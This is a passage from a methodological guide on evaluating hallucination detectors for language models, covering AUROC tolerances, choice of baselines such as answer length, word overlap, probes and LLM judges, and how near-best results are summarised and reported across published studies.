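An author should base the tolerance on how many extra errors a user would accept in exchange for the detector's other advantages, such as lower cost. AUROC is not an error count, so the author has to convert differences in AUROC into numbers of extra errors.

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, 300 of the answers are hallucinated, and the application withholds the 200 answers with the highest scores. For the table, we assume that the scores of hallucinated and correct answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread.

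| AUROC | Gap to a detector at 0.80 | Hallucinated answers shown to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 165 |
| 0.78 | 0.02 | 171 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 180 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 193 |

A gap of 0.02 means that about six more hallucinated answers are shown, and a gap of 0.10 means about 28 more. The number of withheld answers is fixed, so each extra hallucination shown also means one more correct answer withheld. If the operator would accept ten more of each error for a cheaper detector, the tolerance is about 0.035. By this measure, the tolerance of 0.10 at which EigenScore looks near-best in all 12 cells is loose.

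How AUROC translates into missed hallucinations depends on the shape of the score distributions. Two detectors with equal AUROCs can miss different numbers of hallucinations when the application withholds 20% of answers, because one may be better at the top of the ranking and the other in the middle. An author who knows the rejection rate should also count the missed hallucinations directly.

The spread of the detectors' results is a poor basis for the tolerance, although using it seems to remove an arbitrary choice. Users do not have to tolerate differences between detectors, because they can choose the better one. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) takes a similar approach when testing whether a language model can replace a human annotator, setting its margin as a fraction of the natural variability among annotators. That is reasonable there, since people who use human annotators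 already tolerate this variability.

Adding a weak detector to the comparison can also widen a tolerance based on spread, which can make another detector near-best without changing its gap. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers with ROUGE-L labels, the standard deviation of the six detectors' AUROCs is 0.111. With a tolerance of half that, 0.055, EigenScore is near-best because its gap is 0.052. Without LogDet, the weakest of the six, the standard deviation is 0.076 and the tolerance is 0.038, so EigenScore is not near-best.

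*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends tying the margin to something substantive, such as a service agreement or an energy budget, and also lists a known noise floor as a possible basis. Using the noise floor would be a mistake for detectors, because a noisier test would then allow a larger gap. Software defaults are also a poor basis. The R package in Du and Hao (2016), *Non-Inferiority Test for Paired ROC Curves*, uses a margin of 0.05 unless the user changes it, and that value is not tied to any particular application.

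The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference that would matter. *The Deterministic Horizon* used an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points, the same as the threshold for the effect the researchers wanted to rule out. They note that a result within the margin is therefore compatible with an effect at the threshold.

A tolerance based on how the detector will be used applies to true AUROCs, so if label noise shrinks the measured gaps, the author has to shrink the tolerance by the same factor.

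## Choosing baselines that could overturn the claim

The gap to best depends as much on the comparison set as on the detector. The table shows how much this choice can matter by comparing semantic entropy with four sets of baselines across the 12 zero-shot cells in *The Illusion of Progress*.

| Rivals of semantic entropy | Cells with a gap of at most 0.05 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore and length-normalised entropy | 12 | 0.049 |
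| All five rivals except effective rank | 11 | 0.117 |
| All five rivals | 10 | 0.125 |
| All five rivals and three length scores | 7 | 0.203 |

Semantic entropy has the same AUROCs in every row. An author who ran only the first comparison could truthfully write "within 0.05 of the best in all 12 cells", and the choice of two rivals wouldn't look odd, since both are well known. But the claim holds only because the comparison omits perplexity, effective rank and LogDet, each of which beats semantic entropy by more than 0.11 on Mistral's TriviaQA answers with ROUGE-L labels.

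(If the suspicious perplexity value for Mistral on SQuAD should be 0.842, the second and third rows drop to 10 and 9 cells. The first row stays at 12, because perplexity isn't in that set.)

A useful baseline is one that could plausibly win, or whose success would explain the detector's success in a less interesting way.

### Random scores and answer length

The simplest baseline assigns each answer a random score. These scores should go through the same pipeline as the detectors' scores, including any step that decides whether a high score indicates hallucination. If the random baseline performs within the tolerance of the best detector, the cell can't support a near-best claim.

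Answer length is almost as easy to compute. *The Illusion of Progress* tests the length of the answer, the average length of the ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of their lengths. With ROUGE-L labels, answer length beats all six detectors in five of the six zero-shot cells, reaching 0.934 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. In the sixth cell, the average length of the samples comes first. ROUGE-L's bias against long answers accounts for much of this, and with judge labels answer length scores only 0.62 to 0.69. Semantic entropy beats all three length scores in every zero-shot cell with judge labels, so length can't explain its success there. But averaged over the three datasets with judge labels, answer length still beats three of the six detectors on Llama and four on Mistral.

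The few-shot results with judge labels are less favorable to EigenScore, which passed as near-best there with average gaps just under 0.04. The standard deviation of the lengths beats it on Llama, at 0.033 behind, and the average length beats it on Mistral, at 0.019 behind. No single length score beats EigenScore on both models, since the average length is 0.063 behind on Llama and the standard deviation is 0.122 behind on Mistral.

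A length baseline is easier to beat on some tasks than on others. In another experiment in the same paper, the model had to answer as briefly as possible, and its correct answers averaged 29.5 in length and its incorrect ones 65.7. When the prompt asked for a detailed answer, the averages were 196.9 and 197.1. A length score would be nearly useless on the detailed answers, so beating it there would prove little.

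A detector should lose its near-best status if a length score beats it in a cell with valid labels. If wrong answers really are longer there, a user can measure length with almost no computation and has no reason to generate ten samples. Losing to the length score in a cell whose labels failed validation should not affect the detector's status, because no result from that cell counts.

The author can also test whether a detector provides information beyond length by computing AUROC only over pairs of answers of about the same length. A detector that only tracks length will score about 0.5 on those pairs. This check matters most for EigenScore, because it correlates strongly with length.

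### Word overlap and likelihood

The obvious baseline for semantic entropy uses the same sampled answers but counts shared words instead of grouping the answers by meaning with an entailment model. Any advantage semantic entropy has over this baseline comes from that model.

In the tests by Mittal and Mittal, word overlap came first on one of the two models, with 0.836, but there were too few correct answers to show that it is better. Li and colleagues provide more data. Averaged over their eight question-answering datasets, word overlap beats semantic entropy by 0.006 to 0.051 on all four main models. For the two Llama models, it is ahead in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and scenario, including summarisation, where one would expect it to fail because the same content can be worded differently. However, they used five samples instead of the ten used in the original tests of semantic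 entropy, which may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage.

*The Illusion of Progress* does not test a word-overlap detector. Semantic entropy ranks first in all six of the paper's zero-shot cells with judge labels, but a detector that counts shared words might have done as well.

Likelihood scores need no extra samples, because the model computes token probabilities as it writes. Perplexity beats semantic entropy by 0.05 to 0.13 on Li and colleagues' question-answering average. In *The Illusion of Progress*, with judge labels, perplexity trails semantic entropy on both models when the prompt has no examples, but is slightly ahead on Llama when the prompt has five. Nobody could have predicted that pattern from earlier results, so the author has to run perplexity in every cell. The plain probability of the whole answer is also worth adding, since Ielanskyi and colleagues found it among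 the top three scores more often than perplexity.

### A check that uses only the text

Some test sets contain deliberately false answers written by people or by models. In HaluEval, the best-known example, ChatGPT wrote the false answers on request. Answers made this way may differ in wording from correct ones, so a detector could learn to tell them apart by their wording rather than by whether they are true.

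*PARALLAX* is the largest test of this problem. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 open-weight models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and six datasets. However, it tested all 22 methods on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. It tested four methods on two datasets for the other 11 models, so it covers about 220 of the 1,584 possible combinations of method, model and dataset.

Its control is a text-similarity score: the cosine between two texts' word-count vectors, with rare words weighted more heavily (TF-IDF). The score uses no hidden states or probabilities. The table compares its AUROC with those of three detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is the paper's own supervised probe, which uses differences between hidden states at four layers.

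| Dataset | Text similarity | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

On the first four datasets, the model processes ready-made answers, and according to the paper the prompt contains both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. DRIFT's score of 0.96 on HaluEval is high, but lower than the 0.98 reported beside it. When the test was repeated with answers that the model wrote freely, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

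The control is also flawed, because its printed formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, which a detector in use does not have. If the correct answer in the dataset is a copy of the reference, any comparison with the reference will separate correct from hallucinated answers, however similar their style. The 0.98 may therefore overstate how well wording alone distinguishes them. A cleaner check would be to train a small classifier on the words of the answers, without the reference, and test it on new questions.

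Other evidence still supports the conclusion about HaluEval. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B to classify answers from the text of the document, question and answer. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.999 on HaluEval, but 0.871 and 0.777 on two datasets where models hallucinated without being told to.

HaluBench is harder to interpret because *PARALLAX* gives two text-similarity scores for it, 0.77 in the results table and about 0.50 in a figure that presents the dataset as free of wording cues. The paper uses 0.77 to calculate DRIFT's lead over the control. If 0.77 is correct, wording explains part of the 0.91 that both probes score on HaluBench.

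### A supervised probe, if labels exist

SAPLMA, a method from 2023, equals or beats almost every newer method in *PARALLAX* on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. Its average AUROC across the 12 models is 0.706 on TruthfulQA and 0.879 on HaluBench. Leaving it out would have made DRIFT look much better. The next table shows how many of the 24 model-dataset pairs have DRIFT as near-best, with a tolerance of 0.05.

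| Rivals of DRIFT | Cells with a gap of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 24 |
| SelfCheckGPT and SAPLMA | 21 |
| SelfCheckGPT, SAPLMA and DRIFT without the differences | 17 |

Against SelfCheckGPT alone, DRIFT is first in all 24. The last baseline in the table is a simplified version of DRIFT that joins the hidden states end to end instead of subtracting one layer from another. Its averages are 0.718 and 0.883, compared with 0.669 and 0.879 for DRIFT. Subtracting layers, the new idea in DRIFT, therefore brings no visible benefit. To its credit, the paper reports this. Any new detector should be compared with a version that lacks its new part, because a near-best result doesn't show why the detector works.

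Probes could also overturn the good record of semantic entropy. *The Illusion of Progress* tested two models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which Li and colleagues also tested. Both studies used judge labels from GPT-4o-mini. In Li and colleagues' question-answering average for Llama-3.1-8B, the probe SAPLMA scores 0.810 and semantic entropy 0.625. The two studies share only some datasets, but the 0.185 gap is unlikely to shrink below 0.05 on the others.

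An author can reasonably exclude probes because most users have no labelled answers. The claim then becomes "near-best among detectors that need no labels". If users have labels from some other task, the fair baseline is a probe trained on that task. Such a probe can do worse than guessing. DRIFT, for example, scores 0.725 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, but 0.327 after training on MedHallu.

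### A plain LLM judge as the detector

People usually use LLM judges as labellers and give them the reference answer. A judge can also be a detector if it is given only what the application has at run time.

Chen and colleagues tested this on TRIVIA+, their human-annotated benchmark. It contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions that come with a document, sometimes a very long one, and 35% of the answers are hallucinated. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a handwritten prompt, received the document, question and answer and checked whether the document supports everything in the answer. The table gives AUROCs on TRIVIA+ and three older datasets, including Dolly, a set of 100 answers to web questions.

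| Dataset | LLM judge | SelfCheckGPT using Claude | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.815 | 0.906 | 0.999 |
| RAGTruth (question answering) | 0.825 | 0.586 | 0.871 |
| Dolly | 0.692 | 0.733 | – |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.777 |

The judge is never the best method, but it scores within 0.05 of the best on all three datasets whose hallucinations arose naturally. Neither of the other two methods does, although the fine-tuned model has no result for Dolly. The judge makes a new detector harder to justify because it needs no training, no hidden states and only one call to a model that anyone can rent.

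The AUROCs probably understate what a judge can do. This judge answers only yes or no, so most pairs of answers are either ranked correctly or tied. With a yes-or-no score, AUROC is the average of the share of hallucinated answers the judge flags and the share of correct answers it accepts. On TRIVIA+ these shares are 0.82 and 0.71, and the AUROC is 0.766. A judge that gives a probability from 0 to 100 could separate some of the tied answers.

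The judge has the highest F1 on TRIVIA+, at 0.694, against 0.675 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.663 for the fine-tuned model. It leads even though Chen and colleagues set the other two detectors' thresholds to maximise F1 on the test data, as they acknowledge. The lead comes from long documents. Above 5,000 characters, the judge has an F1 of 0.621 and the other two about 0.51 and 0.50. Under 1,000 characters, SelfCheckGPT is ahead of the judge by 0.739 to 0.712.

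### RAGTruth, where near-best can mean near chance

RAGTruth contains human-annotated answers based on retrieved documents. The main text of *PARALLAX* states that all methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on it and that none is significantly better than chance. It calls the dataset an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use a model's activations.

The range is consistent with chance. The sample has 500 answers, with 153 in one class and 347 in the other. If the AUROCs use all of them, a random detector's AUROC has a standard error of 0.028, and the best of 20 random detectors would score about 0.55 on average. If they use only the fifth that the researchers held out for testing, the standard error is 0.063 and the best of 20 would score about 0.62. A detector's score of 0.55 could therefore be due to chance.

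But the paper's results table contradicts its text. It gives 0.78 for a probe that uses the variance of hidden states across samples, and 0.39 for PRISM. The paper doesn't discuss the 0.78. If it is right, RAGTruth isn't unsolved, and every other method in the study is at least 0.21 behind. If it is a misprint, the best score is 0.57, and nine of the other 20 methods tested there are within 0.05 of it.

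Li and colleagues also tested probes on RAGTruth and found that they performed well above chance. On their four main models, SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78, and MIND between 0.63 and 0.84. The studies differ in at least two ways that could matter.

| | *PARALLAX* | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | apparently six older models | the model under test | six older models |
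| Who labelled them | people | GPT-4o-mini | people |
| SAPLMA | 0.46 | 0.70–0.78 | not tested |
| Highest AUROC | 0.57 in the text, 0.78 in the table | 0.70–0.84 | 0.871 |

*PARALLAX* describes the answers as freely generated, which is true of the original dataset. But according to Chen and colleagues, versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B wrote those answers, and the human labels apply to them. So Llama-3.3-70B, whose hidden states the probes used, was presumably reading text by other models. In the general procedure of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the tested model writes new answers, GPT-4o-mini labels them, and a supervised probe such as SAPLMA learns from those labels.

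One possible explanation is that a model's hidden states may contain more information about errors when it generates text than when it processes someone else's. Another is that the supervised probes of Li and colleagues may have learned GPT-4o-mini's labelling biases, as Santilli and colleagues' probe learned ROUGE-L's bias toward short answers. The models, training set sizes and probe details also differ, so neither explanation is established. To separate them, one could have people label some of the newly generated answers and GPT-4o-mini label some of the original ones, then test the same probe on all four combinations of answer set and labeller.

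The conflict shows that "near-best on RAGTruth" is an incomplete claim, because two papers can use that name for the same questions and documents but different answers with different labels.

Chen and colleagues used the original answers and the human labels, and their judge reached 0.825 and their fine-tuned model 0.871. A method that reads the document and the answer can therefore detect these errors. They tested only the question-answering part, whereas the sample in *PARALLAX* also includes news, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a detector at 0.55, which looked near-best among methods at chance, is probably more than 0.25 behind a judge that takes an afternoon to set up.

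### Giving every baseline a fair chance

A strong baseline that is run badly is no more likely to overturn the claim than one that is left out. Authors usually spend far more time on their new detector than on each rival, so the comparison tends to favor the new detector.

As with EigenScore, one name can cover different implementations. *PARALLAX* reimplemented MIND with training labels derived from entropy, and reports 0.51 on RAGTruth. Li and colleagues report at least 0.63 there for a detector of the same name. Some of the difference may come from the implementation rather than from instability in MIND itself. The inventors' official code is the best starting point. The author should first use it to reproduce a published result, then run it on the new cells. If the new set-up forces a change, such as a different layer, the comparison should include both versions.

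Sampling methods are easy to handicap by accident. The main text of *PARALLAX* describes ten random samples per prompt, but its appendix says that all generation used a temperature of 0, which makes the model choose its most probable token every time. If the appendix is right, the ten samples were practically identical, so EigenScore would give every answer the same score and its AUROC would be exactly 0.50. The paper reports 0.50 on four of the six datasets, but 0.59 and 0.55 on the other two, which suggests that the samples varied at least sometimes. Until someone checks the code, the low scores of sampling methods in this study are weak evidence against them.

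SelfCheckGPT had a different handicap in the tests by Chen and colleagues. They drew three samples per question from GPT-4-mini or Claude, although other models had written the answers, so they measured whether two models agree rather than whether one model is consistent. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.58 to 0.59 on RAGTruth in these tests. Li and colleagues drew five samples from the model that wrote the answer and got 0.61 to 0.71, though they used different answers and labels.

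Li and colleagues have a good way to prevent any detector from getting luckier samples than another. They generate each answer and its five samples once, store them with the token probabilities and hidden states, and let every detector use whatever its level of access allows. But five samples may suit some detectors better than others, so the author should also run the main rivals with the number of samples their inventors recommend.

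Equal tuning means giving each method the same labelled validation data and trying about the same number of settings for each. If the author tries 20 settings for the new detector, they should also try 20 for each baseline. Supervised methods should all train on the same labelled answers.

Detectors don't have to take the same amount of computing time, but readers need to see how much each one takes. Li and colleagues measure the time to apply a detector to a fixed number of answers and split it into preparing the inputs, training and scoring. In *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA takes about 0.11 seconds per prompt on TruthfulQA once the hidden states are stored, and DRIFT takes 1.19 seconds for a slightly lower AUROC. SelfCheckGPT needs ten more runs of the language model, which takes about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt at 70 billion parameters. A fast detector can be a sensible choice even with a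 gap of 0.05, but a slow one with the same gap needs some other advantage.

### When to stop adding baselines

An author may object that a reviewer can always ask for another detector. The objection has some force, because adding a rival can never reduce a detector's gap to best, and each addition creates another chance to fail. No finite comparison set can support the claim that a detector is "near-best among all possible detectors".

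A stopping rule can keep the list finite without letting the author choose easy opponents:

1. Include every cheap signal that could explain the result. A signal qualifies if it takes almost no effort to compute, the detector's inputs contain it, and there is some reason to expect it to differ between hallucinated and correct answers.
2. Include the strongest known method for each level of access that the claim allows.

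The table applies the rule to question answering. Its last column relies mainly on averages from Li and colleagues, so it will need updating.

| What the detector may use | Cheap signals | Strong method |
|---|---|---|
| One answer and any supplied document | random scores, length, words of the answer | LLM judge |
| Several sampled answers | word overlap, average and spread of length | SelfCheckGPT |
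| Token probabilities | perplexity, probability of the whole answer | self-evaluation (with the Qwen3 models) |
| Hidden states, no labels | the detector without its new part | EigenScore, or MIND trained without labels |
| Hidden states and labels | a probe on a single layer | SAPLMA |

Each row adds to those above it. A detector that uses token probabilities should also be compared with the baselines that use only text, because anyone who can run the detector can run those too. It doesn't have to be compared with a probe, provided the claim explicitly excludes methods that use hidden states.

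People can disagree about which baseline is the "strongest known", so the author should take it from a comparison that someone else published and set a cut-off date before running any experiments. A better method that appears after that date makes the claim outdated but not false. Variants of a signal already on the list can be left out unless there is a reason to expect a different result. For example, another way of counting shared words is unlikely to matter, but average length and the spread of lengths behaved differently on Llama and Mistral.

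By this rule, the comparison set in *The Illusion of Progress* covers length and likelihood well and includes EigenScore for hidden states. To test a claim that semantic entropy is near-best with judge labels and no training data, it would also need word overlap, SelfCheckGPT, self-evaluation and an LLM judge. Word overlap would be the first to add, since it can reuse the ten samples the researchers already have. Testing the LLM judge would also require human labels, because it could share errors with the judge that labelled the answers. The study's 200 human-annotated answers are too few to resolve a gap of 0.05.

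## Reporting near-best results

Most readers won't read every AUROC in a results table, so they rely on the author's summary. The table below summarises the 12 zero-shot cells of *The Illusion of Progress*, as printed, in five common ways.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean rank | Cells won | Elo rating | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 2.00 | 7 | 1240 | 0.125 |
| EigenScore | 0.731 | 2.50 | 1 | 1150 | 0.098 |
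| Effective rank | 0.695 | 2.92 | 4 | 1090 | 0.285 |
| Perplexity | 0.687 | 3.63 | 0 | 990 | 0.287 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.619 | 4.75 | 0 | 810 | 0.304 |
| LogDet | 0.572 | 5.21 | 0 | 720 | 0.323 |

Semantic entropy leads in every column except the last. Effective rank wins four cells and EigenScore wins one, but EigenScore is ahead of effective rank on every other measure.

### Averages and win counts

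The mean reflects the size of differences, but a very good cell can offset a very bad one. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, objects to averaging over datasets for this reason and because scores from unrelated problems may not be comparable. Averaging makes more sense for related problems, such as databases on one disease from several institutions. Effective rank averages 0.765 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.624 with judge labels, so its overall mean of 0.695 doesn't describe its performance under either.

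Win counts ignore everything below first place, and they are weak evidence when there are few datasets. Two equally good detectors should each win about half the time. According to Demšar's table, one of them has to win on at least 10 of 12 independent datasets for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Semantic entropy beats EigenScore in only 7 of the 12 cells.

Demšar argues that counting only statistically significant wins, as some authors do, makes the comparison less reliable. If A beats B on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly, the count is zero, even though A would be very unlikely to win on all of them by chance.

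### Mean ranks and critical-difference diagrams

Mean ranks use every position, but they depend on which other detectors are in the table. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) show how an author could exploit this. They compared time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. Replacing one weak classifier with another reversed the order of two stronger ones and made the difference between them significant. Adding a deliberately weakened version of a classifier also improved the original's position.

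The same trick can change which hallucination detector ranks first. Suppose an author adds two copies of EigenScore that score 0.001 and 0.002 lower than the original in every cell. Both copies beat semantic entropy wherever EigenScore does, so semantic entropy's mean rank worsens from 2.00 to 2.83. EigenScore stays at 2.50 and takes first place. The copies don't change any detector's mean AUROC or gap to best.

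A critical-difference diagram, which Demšar introduced, places the methods along a line by mean rank and draws a bar joining those that don't differ significantly. In the version that compares every pair, two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least this far apart:

CD = q √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of independent datasets, and q comes from a table. For six methods at the 5% level, q is 2.850. Treating the 12 cells as independent gives a critical difference of 2.18.

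At that value, one bar joins perplexity to semantic entropy, which has the best mean rank, and another joins it to LogDet, which has the worst. An author could truthfully write that perplexity is "not significantly different from the best detector", but perplexity isn't significantly different from the worst detector either. In a similar case, Demšar concludes that the data are insufficient to say which group the method belongs to.

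The 12 cells also come from only three datasets. With N = 3, the critical difference is 4.35, which is larger than any difference in the table, so one bar would join all six detectors.

Whether two methods differ significantly can depend on the others in the diagram. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) compares seven classifiers on 54 datasets. Two of them differ significantly when tested alongside one pair of other classifiers but not alongside another pair, although their accuracies don't change. Many newer diagrams use a test based only on the two methods' results. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that the other methods still affect significance, because the correction for multiple tests depends on their number and performance. They recommend comparing methods in pairs. For semantic entropy and EigenScore, such a comparison could give a mean difference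 of 0.021 and a record of 7 wins to 5, and adding a third detector would change neither figure. But pairwise results don't show how far a detector is from the best one in each cell, so a near-best claim also needs those gaps.

### Elo ratings

Ielanskyi and colleagues summarise their experiments with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A game is a comparison of two methods on one combination of dataset and model, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. They compute the ratings as follows:

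1. Give every method 1,000 points.
2. Pick a combination and two methods at random, and see which method wins.
3. Calculate how likely the winner was to win: E = 1 / (1 + 10^((loser's rating − winner's rating)/400)). Add 2 × (1 − E) points to the winner's rating and subtract the same number from the loser's.
4. Repeat for 100,000 steps and average each rating over the last 1,000.

If the two ratings are equal, E is 0.5 and the winner gains one point. A method that is 400 points ahead has an E of 10/11, so its odds of winning are 10 to 1. It gains 0.18 points for a win and loses 1.82 for a defeat. The table above shows roughly where the ratings would settle. Semantic entropy is about 85 points ahead of EigenScore there, which corresponds to winning 62% of games. It actually won 58%.

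Elo can rank methods that ran on different, partly overlapping sets of tasks, but this is risky for detectors, because a detector tested only on tasks that suit it will get too high a rating. When every detector runs in every cell, Elo gives the same order as mean rank, because both depend only on how many pairwise comparisons each detector wins.

The 100,000 steps don't add evidence. Ielanskyi and colleagues list 26 combinations of dataset and model, five of them for code, so the program replays the same few results thousands of times. They also report the variance over the last 1,000 steps, but this comes from the random order of the games and doesn't reflect how much the ratings would change with new datasets. If a detector wins every game, its rating keeps rising for as long as the program runs.

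Elo ratings also don't show how good the detectors are in absolute terms, since the average rating is 1,000 even if they are all useless. Ielanskyi and colleagues partly solve this by also rating a random baseline. The baseline's rating was high for models without instruction tuning, which showed that the detectors did poorly on those models.

Win counts, ranks and Elo don't measure how large the gaps between detectors are. Suppose detector A beats detector B by 0.001 AUROC in nine cells and loses by 0.30 in the tenth. A has nine wins to one, a mean rank of 1.1 against 1.9, and an Elo lead of about 380 points. But B is the better choice for most users, because its mean AUROC is 0.029 higher and it is never more than 0.001 behind.

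The largest gap describes only one cell. A detector that was 0.098 behind the best detector in all 12 cells would have the same largest gap as EigenScore. Authors should therefore report the largest gap together with the number of cells within the tolerance.

### How averaging changed the winner in HalluScan

In HalluScan, which method ranks first depends on how the mean is calculated. Cherif reports AUROCs for self-evaluation and for self-consistency, which measures agreement among five sampled answers.

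| How the AUROC is calculated | Self-evaluation | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 answers pooled | 0.688 | 0.638 |
| Average over nine cells | 0.627 | 0.686 |
| TruthfulQA, four models pooled | 0.710 | 0.677 |
| Natural Questions, four models pooled | 0.555 | 0.64 |
| ARC-Challenge, four models pooled | 0.715 | 0.932 |

Cherif attributes the reversal to self-consistency's AUROC of 0.932 on ARC-Challenge, which counts for more when every cell has equal weight. But that figure isn't one of the nine values in the average. It rests on only five hallucinated answers, all from SmolLM2, the only model with a defined AUROC on ARC-Challenge. In SmolLM2's cell, self-consistency scores 0.778. The 0.932 is higher because it pools the models, so it also compares SmolLM2's hallucinations with other models' correct answers.

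The reversal doesn't depend on those five answers. Without the ARC-Challenge cell, self-consistency would average about 0.675 and self-evaluation at most 0.667. The upper limit for self-evaluation assumes that its score in that cell was 0.307, the lowest AUROC in the study.

The pooled figure is the exception. Self-evaluation wins that comparison because it tends to give higher scores to answers from the datasets with more errors. The models hallucinated on 93% of TruthfulQA questions, 74% of Natural Questions and 2.5% of ARC-Challenge. Pooling gives about 339 hallucinated answers and 261 correct ones, or roughly 88,000 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. Only about 13% of these pairs come from the same dataset. The published figures imply that self-evaluation orders about 60% of the same-dataset pairs correctly, compared with about 67% for self-consistency. For pairs from different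 datasets, self-evaluation orders about 70% correctly and self-consistency about 63%.

That advantage matters for an application that receives all three kinds of question in similar proportions, but not for someone whose questions are all of one kind. The average over cells is more relevant to that person, but each cell has only 50 answers. The 95% interval for the difference between the two methods across the nine cells runs from −0.123 to 0.014, so the study doesn't establish which is better. An author who reports only one of the two averages should explain why it fits the intended use, and preferably choose it in advance.

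### Percentages of an AUROC

The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports that some detectors' performance drops by up to 45.9% when an LLM judge supplies the labels instead of ROUGE-L. The 45.9% figure is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a difference of 0.268.

A drop is normally expressed as a percentage of the starting value, which here gives 31%. The 45.9% comes from dividing by the final value, 0.584. The drop can also be measured relative to chance, since a detector with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than guessing. Perplexity's margin over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, or by 76%.

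The paper is inconsistent about the divisor it uses for percentage changes. Its main results table divides by the score with judge labels, but its table comparing prompts divides by the score with ROUGE-L labels. The fall in effective rank's average score on Llama, from 0.765 to 0.638, is therefore 20.2% in the first table and 16.7% in the second.

"Up to" is also misleading because it describes only the most extreme of 36 changes (six detectors in six combinations of model and dataset). The average change is a fall of 0.07, and eight of the 36 are increases. Length-normalised entropy improved on all three datasets with Llama, and slightly on average over both models, even though the paper concludes that performance drops steeply "across all methods".

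Writing "AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584" avoids the ambiguity of a percentage and takes no more space. Percentage gains are ambiguous too. An improvement from 0.60 to 0.63 is 5% of the starting value or 30% of the lead over chance, and an author who can choose will be tempted to report the larger figure.

### A reporting template

A reader can check a near-best claim if the author supplies the items below. The right-hand column gives these items for semantic entropy, using the same 12 cells.

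| Item | Semantic entropy in *The Illusion of Progress* |
|---|---|
| Cells, and why the author chose them | 12: Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B; NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, as established question-answering datasets; ROUGE-L at 0.3 and a GPT-4o-mini judge; zero-shot prompt |
| Comparison set | EigenScore, effective rank, perplexity, length-normalised entropy, LogDet; length scores left out |
| Tolerance, and date fixed | 0.05, chosen after publication |
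| Best / near-best but not best / neither | 7 / 3 / 2 (judge labels 6 / 0 / 0; ROUGE-L labels 1 / 3 / 2) |
| Worst cell | Mistral, TriviaQA, ROUGE-L labels: 0.726, against 0.851 for effective rank |
| Floor, and lowest AUROC | 0.65; lowest is 0.701 (Mistral, SQuAD, judge labels) |
| Intervals for the gaps | none published; single run |
| Cost | ten sampled answers per question, plus up to 90 entailment checks |

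The breakdown by protocol is more informative than the totals. Semantic entropy is always best with judge labels and rarely best with ROUGE-L labels, but "best in 7 of 12" suggests that it is best slightly more than half the time under any protocol. An author should split the counts by any factor that changes the result this much.

Nobody fixed a tolerance before these results came out, so the counts describe the table but can't serve as a test. In a new study, the author should say when the tolerance was fixed and where that is recorded, for example in a public preregistration. The first row should include any cells the author planned but dropped, with the reasons. The interval row should give the upper limit of the gap in each cell, from the non-inferiority test.

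The full table of AUROCs should go in an appendix. Ideally, the author also releases every detector's score and every label for each answer, so that readers can add another detector, correct a label or calculate the intervals themselves.

### Bold type, second place and adverbs

Ielanskyi and colleagues observe that readers can draw conflicting conclusions from the same results depending on what the author highlights. Papers usually bold the highest score in each column, however small its lead. In the 12 cells above, the highest score leads the second highest by 0.008 to 0.055. Bolding every score within the tolerance of the highest would be more informative. At a tolerance of 0.05, 25 scores would be bold instead of 12, including ten for semantic entropy.

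The second-best detector can also be close behind the best or far behind it. EigenScore comes second in five cells, trailing the best detector by between 0.009 and 0.055. Perplexity comes third on Llama's TriviaQA answers with ROUGE-L labels, but trails by only 0.036. Ranking "best or second best" also gets easier when fewer detectors are compared. If all the detectors are equally good, each has a one-in-three chance of coming first or second out of six, and a two-in-three chance out of three.

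"Consistently" should mean every time, but authors often use it more loosely. *The Illusion of Progress* states that example answers in the prompt "consistently" make evaluation more reliable. In its table, the relative difference between the two protocols shrinks for eight of ten detector-model pairs, but grows for semantic entropy on Llama and length-normalised entropy on Mistral. "In eight of ten cases" would be more accurate. Cherif describes self-evaluation as having "strong and consistent performance" across the three datasets in HalluScan, but it scores 0.555 on Natural Questions, which is close to chance.

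The word "usually" has a different weakness, because duplicate protocols can change whether it is true. Semantic entropy usually comes first, in 7 of 12 cells. Adding a second word-overlap protocol that ranked the detectors exactly as ROUGE-L does would make that 8 of 18, which is less than half.

### One claim in three honest versions

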